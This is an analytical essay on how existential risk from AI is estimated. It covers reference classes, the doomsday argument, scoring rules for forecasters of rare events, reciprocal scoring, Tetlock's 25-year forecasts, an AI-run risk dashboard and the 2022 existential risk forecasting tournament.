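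The same post considers extinctions of other species. An average species has about one chance in a million of dying out in a given year, or 0.01% per century. But about a third of all mammal species died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, when humans were spreading across the world. The estimated risk to humanity depends heavily on whether we compare ourselves to mammals in general or to mammals that met a more capable species.

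In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) collected many such comparisons and used them to estimate the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction within about 50 years.

| Reference class | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Species that faced a newly capable species | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.3% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0.07% |
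| Other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0.005% |

The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest. A geometric mean would reduce the 6.7% average to about 0.5%.

The data contribute little to the estimate in the row for earlier inventions, which depends entirely on the prior and on which inventions we count. No invention has caused human extinction, so the observed frequency is zero. Freitas Groff avoids an estimate of zero by starting from a standard statistical prior. After n inventions that did not cause extinction, this prior gives the next one a 0.5/(n + 1) chance of doing so. Counting seven earlier inventions as threatening gives about 6%, while counting eighty gives about 0.6%.

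Freitas Groff calls the work rough and concludes that a reasonable starting estimate is anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He thinks this is enough to show that worry about AI doesn't depend on speculation alone, and that most of the comparisons don't support a probability of doom above 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical and say such comparisons are no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That seems too strong, because the fate of the large mammals is at least some evidence about what can happen to a species that meets a more capable one. But Freitas Groff's range is too wide to show whether AI deserves more or less attention than pandemics.

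Our survival so far is another possible reference class. If people had faced a constant 0.01% risk of extinction every year for 200,000 years, their chance of lasting this long would be about two in a billion. This suggests that natural risks are small, although Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, finds flaws in the inference and thinks the risks may be larger than it implies. Either way, we can't infer from our survival that a technology is safe if it has existed for only a tiny part of that time.

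### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument needs almost no data. It assumes that you have no reason to think you were born especially early or late among all the humans who will ever live. It would then be surprising to be among the first 1%, so humanity probably won't produce a hundred times as many people as have lived so far.

*Apocalypse Now?* (Simpson 2016) turns this into an annual risk. If r people have been born so far, Simpson derives a probability of B/(B + r) that fewer than B more will ever be born. About 100 billion people have been born, and at the current rate another 14 billion will be born in the next hundred years. The formula therefore gives a chance of 14/(14 + 100), or about 12%, that humanity ends within that time. After allowing for uncertainty about how many people have ever lived, Simpson gets 13% for this century, or about 0.2% a year.

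The main objection to the doomsday argument is that your existence is evidence for a large population. Suppose humanity will produce either 200 billion or 200 trillion people, and both seemed equally likely at first. Being roughly the 100 billionth person is a thousand times as likely in the smaller population, because it has a thousandth as many birth ranks. But the larger population gives you a thousand times as many chances to exist. The two effects cancel, and the odds return to even. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* develops this objection.

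Simpson replies that a universe with many people could contain many small civilisations instead of a few huge ones, so your existence doesn't show that ours will be large. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, argues that the case for counting your existence as evidence is flawed or inconclusive. The dispute remains open, and the argument also has its own reference class problem. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* points out that the answer could easily change by a factor of ten depending on who counts as one of "us", and asks whether descendants with computers in their brains would count. Simpson thinks this dependence is harmless as long as people don't choose the class to suit recent events.

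The 0.2% would be of little use to policymakers even if the argument were sound. The formula contains only numbers of births, so it would give the same answer if nobody had invented computers or nuclear weapons, and policymakers couldn't use it to decide which danger to work on.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculation that relies on theory can only be as reliable as the theory. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this point to risk estimates, with X as the catastrophe and A as the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A report that calculates a risk has actually calculated P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true.

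To get P(X) itself, note that X must happen either with A true or with A false, so P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A). The probability that two things are both true is the probability of the second multiplied by the probability of the first given the second. Therefore:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. We think there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flawed argument then contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to our estimate. The possibility that the argument is sound adds only about one in a billion, so our estimate should be about a thousand times the report's.

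The chance of a flaw may even be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a model suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. Serious, high-stakes work also goes wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one kind of lithium.

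Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York could produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space without destroying the stars. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation, but it relied on about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk.

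In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety case. Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to notice if Earth had been destroyed. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

Ord and colleagues then considered the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people at the time, so a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would allow a risk of about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. A sceptic could reply that a mistake in a safety proof does little to make a disaster likely. It is hard to say who is right, because nobody knows how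 to estimate the chance of disaster given a flaw. CERN's defenders gave a better answer by offering several independent arguments, so that the danger would be real only if all of them failed.

The formula can change small estimates by a much larger factor than large ones. P(X) can't be lower than P(X|A)P(A), so if an argument has a 50% chance of being sound, doubts about it can at most halve its estimate. A 10% risk would fall to no less than 5%. The same doubts could raise an estimate of 1 in a billion to 1 in 2,000, if the chance of catastrophe given a flaw were 1 in 1,000. The same problem affects estimates very close to 100%, because they imply a tiny chance of survival.

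The chance that an argument is wrong matters for people who think the risk from AI is negligible. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 but admits a 10% chance of error in their reasoning must think the risk would be below 0.1% even if that reasoning is wrong. But the same calculation doesn't support high estimates. If an argument for a 10% risk has only a 1% chance of being sound, it shows only that the risk is at least 0.1%.

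### What is left when only judgement remains

Most AI risk estimates are subjective judgements rather than calculations. Narayanan and Kapoor say that asking for a subjective probability only frees forecasters from having to explain their reasoning. Their intuition must still draw on past cases or some theory, and it will be unreliable if both of those are.

titotal gives eight reasons why such estimates vary so much. People have to make up some of their inputs, and the available data rarely cover the events that matter. A probability also has no natural lower limit. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it is more than ten thousand and less than a billion or so, but a guess at the chance of extinction can be wrong by any factor. The other reasons are anchoring on numbers people have just seen, a mistaken idea of humility, errors that build up over many steps, ordinary biases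 and groupthink.

Anchoring can greatly change people's estimates of existential risk. In a survey of 912 college graduates by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, the researchers first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. In each case, the two medians are so far apart that at least one must be wrong by a factor of hundreds. This shows how little people's intuitions constrain their answers, but the respondents were members of the public, so it doesn't show that experts are as easily swayed.

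titotal's point about humility is that people often treat ignorance as a reason to avoid small probabilities. An imaginary friend named Ed knows nothing about supervolcanoes, so he gives the one at Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years, to avoid sounding overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

Errors over many steps can push an estimate down instead. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that he had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to about 1.6%. But a candidate who survives the first few stages is probably stronger than he seemed, so his chances at the later ones should rise. People who multiply the steps in a story about AI catastrophe can make the same mistake.

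Groupthink can then hide the problem. If a respected researcher says 5% and others adjust their answers towards it, their agreement adds little evidence to the first guess. titotal concludes that existential risk estimates are too uncertain to be informative.

### A difference of degree

Defenders can reply that every estimate depends on judgement. An insurer has to decide which drivers are similar. Philip Tetlock notes that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015, but could also count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Even for the asteroid estimate, someone has to choose a threshold for global catastrophe, and no model can calculate the chance that it is itself wrong.

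Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, writing that AI's lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind". But that makes their elimination argument weaker than it looks, because premise 2 can then only mean that past cases provide too little evidence, not that they provide none. How much is enough depends on what someone wants to do with the number.

Still, AI estimates depend far more on judgement than asteroid estimates do. Judgement about the asteroid threshold can change the answer about fortyfold, but astronomers can check the other steps of the calculation against observations. For AI, the choice of reference class alone can change the answer more than a thousandfold, and no observation so far shows which class is right. "Guess" is a fair word for a precise figure such as 3% or 10%, but less so for the claim that the risk is neither negligible nor close to certain.

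Small asteroid impacts help researchers estimate the risk from larger ones because physics explains how the damage grows with the asteroid's size. Incidents with today's AI systems might one day help them estimate the risk from more capable systems in the same way, but someone would first have to show how the harm grows with capability.

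## Whether skill at rare and distant events can be measured

People often trust forecasters who can't fully explain their numbers, as long as they have usually been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay for AI as Normal Technology that a track record can't justify this trust for existential risk. They imagine forecaster A, who puts the risk from AI at 1%, and forecaster B, who puts it at one in a million. Even if A has the better record, that is no reason to prefer A's figure. A may be slightly better calibrated on everyday questions, which make up most of any record, and still exaggerate the probability of very rare events ten-thousandfold. They use a thought experiment to argue that no realistic record could reveal the exaggeration.

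### Two forecasters who differ only on rare events

Suppose forecasters F and G each forecast a different set of events. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even an event with a one in a million chance. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of F getting the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

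These numbers depend on e, the lowest probability that G will give, which is 0.01 here. F and G differ only on events with a true probability p below e, which make up a fraction e of the total. On such an event, F's expected Brier score is better than G's by (e − p)². This difference averages e²/3 as p runs from 0 to e, so F's average lead over all events is e × e²/3, or e³/3. The same steps for the logarithmic score give an average lead of about e/4 on the rare events and e²/4 over all events.

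With e at 0.01, F leads by only 0.000025 per event on the logarithmic score and 0.0000003 on the Brier score. Luck has a much larger effect, because even a perfect forecaster scores badly whenever something unlikely happens. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1 under either rule. The average over N events then has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N), which must shrink to at least the size of F's lead before the lead starts to show:

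Logarithmic score: √(0.1/N) = e²/4, so N = 1.6/e⁴ = 160 million

Brier score: √(0.1/N) = e³/3, so N = 0.9/e⁶ = 900 billion

Narayanan and Kapoor's figures of a hundred million and a trillion are 1/e⁴ and 1/e⁶ with e = 0.01, and they leave out constant factors. A 95% chance of picking the right forecaster would require several times more.

### Giving both forecasters the same questions

The numbers are this large mainly because F and G answer different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out the case where both forecasters get the same questions, so of the figures from here to the end of the table, only the two in its first two rows are theirs.

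F and G now give identical answers to 99% of the questions and get identical scores on them, so luck on those questions cancels out. On the other 1%, F gains a little each time nothing happens and loses more each time a rare event occurs. F's average lead on the logarithmic score is still e²/4. But the variance of the difference between the two scores is now only about e²/4 as well, or 0.000025. For a 95% chance of coming out ahead, F's lead has to equal 1.645 standard deviations:

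e²/4 = 1.645 × √((e²/4)/N), so N ≈ 10.8/e² ≈ 108,000

The Brier score does about equally well, needing 8/e², or 81,000, questions. F and G still agree on nearly all of these, because only about a thousand concern events with a probability below 1%. An organiser who asked only about such events would need only about a thousand questions.

Some exaggeration is even easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events that are really far less likely. If 1% were right, the chance that none of them would happen is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if none happens, that is evidence that the forecaster's estimates are too high.

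| Test of a forecaster who never goes below 1% | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Comparison on different questions, Brier score | About a trillion |
| Comparison on different questions, logarithmic score | About 100 million |
| Comparison on the same questions, either score | About 100,000 |
| Comparison on the same questions, all about events below 1% | About 1,000 |
| No comparison, events with a true probability near zero | About 300 |

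These tests get harder as the stated probability falls. The number of non-events needed is roughly 3 divided by the probability, so it takes 3,000 non-events to count against a forecaster who keeps saying 0.1% and 30,000 against one who keeps saying 0.01%. The events also have to be independent, and 300 bank failures in the same year wouldn't be, because one financial crisis could cause many of them.

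A forecasting tournament could detect systematic overestimation of tail risks at the 1% level with a few hundred well-chosen questions about events such as coups, earthquakes and bank failures. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call such overestimation "simply empirically undetectable".

Passing such a test wouldn't show that someone is good at estimating the risk of extinction, though. A forecaster can do well on coups by looking up how often they happen, but there is no past frequency to look up for human extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. That record shouldn't lead us to expect aliens, however many elections it covers, because we have no reason to think that skill at forecasting elections carries over to alien landings.

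Narayanan and Kapoor accept track records when the new question resembles the old ones. They count someone's correct predictions of when AI systems would reach various milestones as evidence that the person will predict later milestones well. But nobody can test whether people who are good at predicting milestones, or coups, are also good at predicting extinction.

### Turning a range into one number

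Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the logarithmic score pushes estimates upwards. The penalty is infinite if a forecaster gives an event zero probability and it happens, but small if they overestimate the probability of a rare event. They conclude that it is rational for a forecaster with a wide range of estimates to report the high end of the range.

This is wrong, as an example shows. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance to a reassuring theory of AI, under which the risk of catastrophe is 0.01%, and a 10% chance to an alarming theory, under which the risk is 10%. The mean of these estimates is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1%, while the median is 0.01%.

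| Reported risk | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|
| 0.01%, the median | −0.093 |
| 1%, the mean | −0.056 |
| 10%, the high end | −0.128 |

Scores closer to zero are better, so of the three reports, the mean does best and the high end does worst. The mean is the best report in general. If the forecaster reports r and the mean of their estimates is m, their expected score is m ln r + (1 − m) ln(1 − r), which is highest when r equals m. For a given mean, the spread of the estimates doesn't affect the expected score. Reporting the mean also gives the best expected Brier score.

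Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say in a footnote that the score rewards the mean, but that the median may be closer to what we intuitively call someone's true belief. In the example, the mean is a hundred times the median, because an average of numbers spanning several powers of ten depends almost entirely on the largest ones.

The mean is still the right answer to "how likely is a catastrophe?", since a 10% chance of a 10% risk adds one percentage point. But it depends heavily on the probability given to the alarming theory, which may have very little basis. If the forecaster gave that theory a 20% chance instead of 10%, the mean would double to 2% while the median stayed at 0.01%. Someone who reports 1% may therefore think the risk is probably negligible, and a reader can't tell this from the number.

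### Scoring forecasters against each other

If nobody can compare a forecast with the outcome, one option is to compare it with other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with good forecasting records into two teams that don't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and gets a larger prize the closer they come. If everyone expects the other team to work out the right answer, each person's best strategy is to work it out too.

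People rewarded for agreeing may settle on an answer that takes less work. Karger and colleagues imagine asking Anna, Bob and Charlie how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they have settled on any of these answers, none of them can gain by changing theirs alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and believe that anyone who does it will reach the same number, they can win only by doing it too.

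Someone might also hold back a fact that the other team is unlikely to know. The proposed remedy is large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They offered one group prizes for accuracy, a second group prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third group prizes drawn at random. Prizes for matching made people almost as accurate as prizes for accuracy did. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the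 random-prize group. The accuracy group also did slightly better on a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates.

These questions were easy to research, and everyone could expect the panel to answer them well. A second study came closer to the intended use. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 policies would save from COVID-19. The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Some of their rankings fit later research, such as the low value they put on banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But they rated a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

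The forecasters also had to predict how many people would die with no change in policy, and those predictions could be checked. Their median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September, so the agreement between teams did not prevent an error of about a factor of three.

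According to Narayanan and Kapoor, reciprocal scoring assumes that forecasters get closer to the truth by working harder, and that they have no better way of predicting each other than to look for the truth. They doubt that either assumption holds for AI risk. If little evidence exists, harder work won't bring anyone much closer to the right answer. And since the medians from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament are public, forecasters in a later tournament could predict each other by starting from those medians and adjusting them slightly.

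The mathematical model behind the method has a similar weakness. Karger and colleagues assume that each forecaster gets a noisy but unbiased signal of the truth, so errors cancel out with enough forecasters. If everyone's evidence is skewed the same way, more effort only makes them agree more closely on the wrong number.

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. People who scored well on these also tended to do well on short-range questions, which suggests that the method measures some real skill. The participants with the best reciprocal scores also gave the lowest probabilities for AI risk, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The more skilled forecasters may have seen less danger, but this is only weak evidence that the low estimates are right, because reciprocal scoring rewards guessing the majority's view, which is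 easier for people who already share it.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) suggests applying the same idea to other judgements, such as which explanations are insightful and which measures would reduce a risk most. This may be a better use of the idea than estimating the risk itself, because a panel that agrees on which explanations are good has at least produced explanations that others can criticise.

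### Forecasts that had 25 years to come true

It would be better to check long-range forecasts against what happened, but few old forecasts can be checked. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy found that many were too vague to score. Even when a forecast is precise, the information needed to check it may be secret, or people may have stopped collecting it.

Tetlock had some suitable long-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely certain changes were within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last deadline passed in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They chose changes that are uncommon but not extremely rare. Predicting who would be the American president in 25 years would have been too hard, while it was easy to judge that North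 Korea was more likely than Ireland to build a nuclear bomb.

| | New nuclear powers | Border changes and secessions |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 21 in 1988, 21 in 1997 | 40 in 1997 |
| Share that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Average Brier score, specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average Brier score, others | 0.057 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly did better than the others. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, while the others were wrong 45% of the time. They also beat a formula that predicted every case from the average rate of change, although the formula used the actual rates for the period, which nobody could have known in advance. The forecasters spent only about a minute on each country.

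On questions about borders and secession, specialists had no advantage over other forecasters, and errors grew two and a half times as fast with the length of the forecast. Skill at long-range forecasting therefore depended heavily on the subject, even within world politics. This is another reason not to assume that it carries over to extinction.

The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose easy questions and a calm period of history. But they showed that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, which sceptics such as Nassim Taleb, author of *The Black Swan*, had called impossible.

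The results are less useful for very small probabilities. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and Tetlock told them to round down to zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero. The study can't show whether anyone could distinguish a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

We might be able to test forecasters without waiting for events, by checking whether their estimates for different periods are consistent. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance in five years, and expects the danger to stay constant, should give it a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) in 25 years. In one study, most forecasters who gave 10% or more for the shorter period raised their estimates too little for the longer one. The proliferation specialists came closest to the figures that a constant risk implies, and they were also the most accurate.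 This only hints that consistent forecasters are more accurate, because the risk of a particular event may not stay constant.

### One nuclear war would have reversed the scores

In 1997 the same forecasters estimated the chance that somebody would use nuclear weapons in combat. The proliferation specialists gave an average of 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. No such attack happened by 2022, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then calculated what the scores would have been if an attack had happened.

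| Outcome | Logarithmic score, specialists | Logarithmic score, others |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war by 2022 | −0.09 | −0.21 |
| Nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 | −3.21 | −2.63 |
| Nuclear war between 2007 and 2022 | −1.45 | −1.29 |

The specialists would have lost their lead if either kind of war had happened. We therefore can't tell from their better scores whether they understood the risk or were just less worried about it during a lucky period. Knowing who scored better also doesn't help with the longer forecasts, because the two groups gave almost the same chance of nuclear war within 100 years, 40% and 42%.

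Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for events like this because it penalizes forecasters more for dismissing a disaster that then happens. On that score, the specialists would have lost about five times as much from an early war as they gained from peace, compared with a little over twice as much on the Brier score. But both rules already reward honest forecasts. Changing the rule gives forecasters a stronger reason to think hard about disasters, but it doesn't add evidence about which forecasters are right.

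Taleb also complains that yes-or-no questions in forecasting tournaments ignore how bad an extreme event gets. A forecaster who correctly predicts "more than a million deaths" gets the same score whether two million people die or two billion. Asking about several levels of harm partly answers this objection.

### Small disasters as evidence about large ones

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard that does this with AI models as the forecasters. Every week, four leading models search the web and estimate the chances of epidemics, cyberattacks, AI systems acting against their users' wishes, and catastrophes that kill at least 10% of humanity. The dashboard shows the median of their estimates.

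| Deadline | AI-caused catastrophe | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| End of 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

These figures date from September 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute launched the dashboard. The models' estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The median of these four forecasts is also weaker evidence than a median of four independent ones, because two of the models came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and they probably learned from much of the same text.

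Harford sees an advantage in asking about smaller losses of money and life, because we can observe them and may learn something about larger risks from them. If AI incidents that kill a thousand people turn out to be half as common as the models forecast, and if small and large disasters have the same causes, we should also lower our estimate of how likely the large ones are.

But small and large disasters may have different causes. An AI system capable of taking over the world might not cause any smaller disasters first. The dashboard's thresholds also count 100,000 deaths the same as $220 billion in damage. A cyberattack could cause that much damage without killing anyone, and we would learn little from it about the risk of extinction. Even when the causes are similar, a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity is about 800,000 times as deadly as an incident that kills a thousand people.

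Running the dashboard every week doesn't give the models a track record on catastrophes either. Fifty-two weekly forecasts of the same event are closer to one test than to 52. If the forecast is 0.01% a year, about 30,000 independent years without a catastrophe would be needed to count against it.

People will soon be able to check some of its other forecasts. For example, the models forecast that the best AI system will score 176 on an index of AI capabilities in March 2027, which is a few months away. Their estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is 1.42 times as high under an assumption of faster progress than they forecast, but people have no comparable way to check that increase.

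### What AI forecasters can do so far

AI forecasters have improved quickly. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), the best model got 65% of true-or-false questions right, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for a crowd of human forecasters. In July 2026 an AI matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. An AI also came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions on subjects such as elections and wars.

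AI models make it easier to run large tests of forecasting skill, because a model can carefully answer a hundred thousand questions, far more than any person could. The harder part now is finding enough independent questions about rare events that will have clear answers.

People still mostly check AI forecasters on distant questions by comparing them with each other. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports forecasts of whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. One company's AI estimated the chance at 7%, a rival's AI at 8.8%, and a human superforecaster at between 5% and 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but it could also come from shared sources and habits of thought.

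AI models offer a way to test long-range forecasting without waiting. People today can't forecast the collapse of the Soviet Union as if it were 1980, because they know what happened. A model trained only on text written up to 1980 wouldn't have that information, so researchers could immediately score its forecasts for the next 40 years. Zou and colleagues used a version of this method for short-range questions, giving models only news articles from before each event. For the long-range test, researchers would have to make sure that no later information had slipped into the training data, and the test still couldn't include a human extinction.

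AI forecasters are weaker on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. In a test about a year ago, they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. This weakness matters because policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk. Researchers expect gradual improvement but think AI forecasters still lag behind the best human forecasters.

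Even a good conditional forecast may not show what effect a policy would have. Karger and colleagues point out that a forecaster might expect more deaths if a government requires masks, because governments are more likely to require them when an epidemic is bad. Similarly, forecasters might give a higher chance of AI catastrophe if governments restrict AI, because restrictions would probably follow some alarming event. To measure how well AI models can separate cause from correlation, researchers are using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. They can change one decision in a saved game, replay it many times and see how the range of outcomes shifts.

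Forecasts about AI have been unusually poor, with both human and AI superforecasters repeatedly underestimating how fast it would progress. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of math problems, by the end of the year, and it solved one. These errors may amount to one large mistake rather than many, since different areas of AI tend to advance together. They still support Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that skill at forecasting politics carries over to AI, but not the suspicion that forecasters exaggerate how powerful AI will become.

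## What forecasting tournaments and expert panels have found

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest tournament on existential risk to date. In March of that year, the tournament's organisers Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-range events that can stand in for long-range ones are hard to find.

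### The 2022 tournament

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with top records on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions. The other 80 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Everyone started by forecasting alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams, and later had the two groups argue with each other. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. They could win money for persuasive arguments and accurate short-range forecasts, and the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-range ones.

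The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. The figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) and those for AI from Hadshar. In the AI rows, "experts" means the 30 or so AI experts.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
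| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

People often quote these numbers loosely. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) says the tournament's forecasters gave roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. That was the median of only the 29 AI experts. There were three times as many superforecasters, and they gave about an eighth of that.

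Individual answers also varied much more than the medians did. Among participants who gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a nonzero probability, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%. Seven others, six of them superforecasters, answered exactly zero.

The two groups agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. When the Institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI only in the survey after the tournament, when dividing $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on any of these risks.

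The gap on AI doesn't seem to come mainly from doubts that powerful AI will arrive. After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, exists by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters'.

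Hadshar says the superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled, but this may be partly because the question's wording changed. The original question was about extinction caused by AI, while the later one was about "human extinction", with no cause named. The new answers, 1% and 6%, match the medians for extinction from any cause in the table above. So assuming that powerful AI arrives may have changed people's views less than the comparison suggests.

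### Four months of argument

According to Karger and colleagues, neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, despite the prizes for good arguments. The people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the Institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and Astral Codex Ten reports that they mostly didn't.

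Some participants blame the format. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions for any to be examined thoroughly. Many of his colleagues suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who found it mysterious how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. He pointed them to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the problem began to look solvable.

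Other participants described their experience in comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One remembered a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Replies often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten the question and had to rely on his notes. Another commenter kept wanting to set up calls. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

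The tournament doesn't show that its participants couldn't be persuaded, because a slow comment thread is a poor way to change anyone's mind. But the format can't fully explain why they still disagreed, because most of the gap also remained in the Institute's later study, which gave sceptics and worried forecasters more time on AI alone.

Scott Alexander changed his estimate more than most of the participants did. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and after reading the results he lowered it to between 20% and 25%. He would have lowered it further if he had found the sceptics' arguments better, but McCluskey's account made them sound like arguments he had already heard and rejected.

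### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the scores. Forecasters did worst on AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results of three language model tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

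| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts.

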